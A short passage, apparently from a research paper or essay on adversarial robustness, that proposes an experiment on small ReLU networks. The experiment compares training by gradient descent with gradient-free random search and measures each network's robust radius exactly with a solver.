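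A cleaner test of the optimiser's effect would train very small ReLU networks on the ordinary classification loss, some with gradient descent and others with a random search that compares only loss values. Both groups would start from the same initial weights and stop at the same training loss. For networks this small, a solver can often compute the robust radius exactly, as Kantchelian and colleagues did for trees, so the measurement would not depend on how well an attack works. The experiment would need many starting points and more than one kind of search, because a single gradient-free method has its own biases, such as letting random weights build up in directions that the data don't use.
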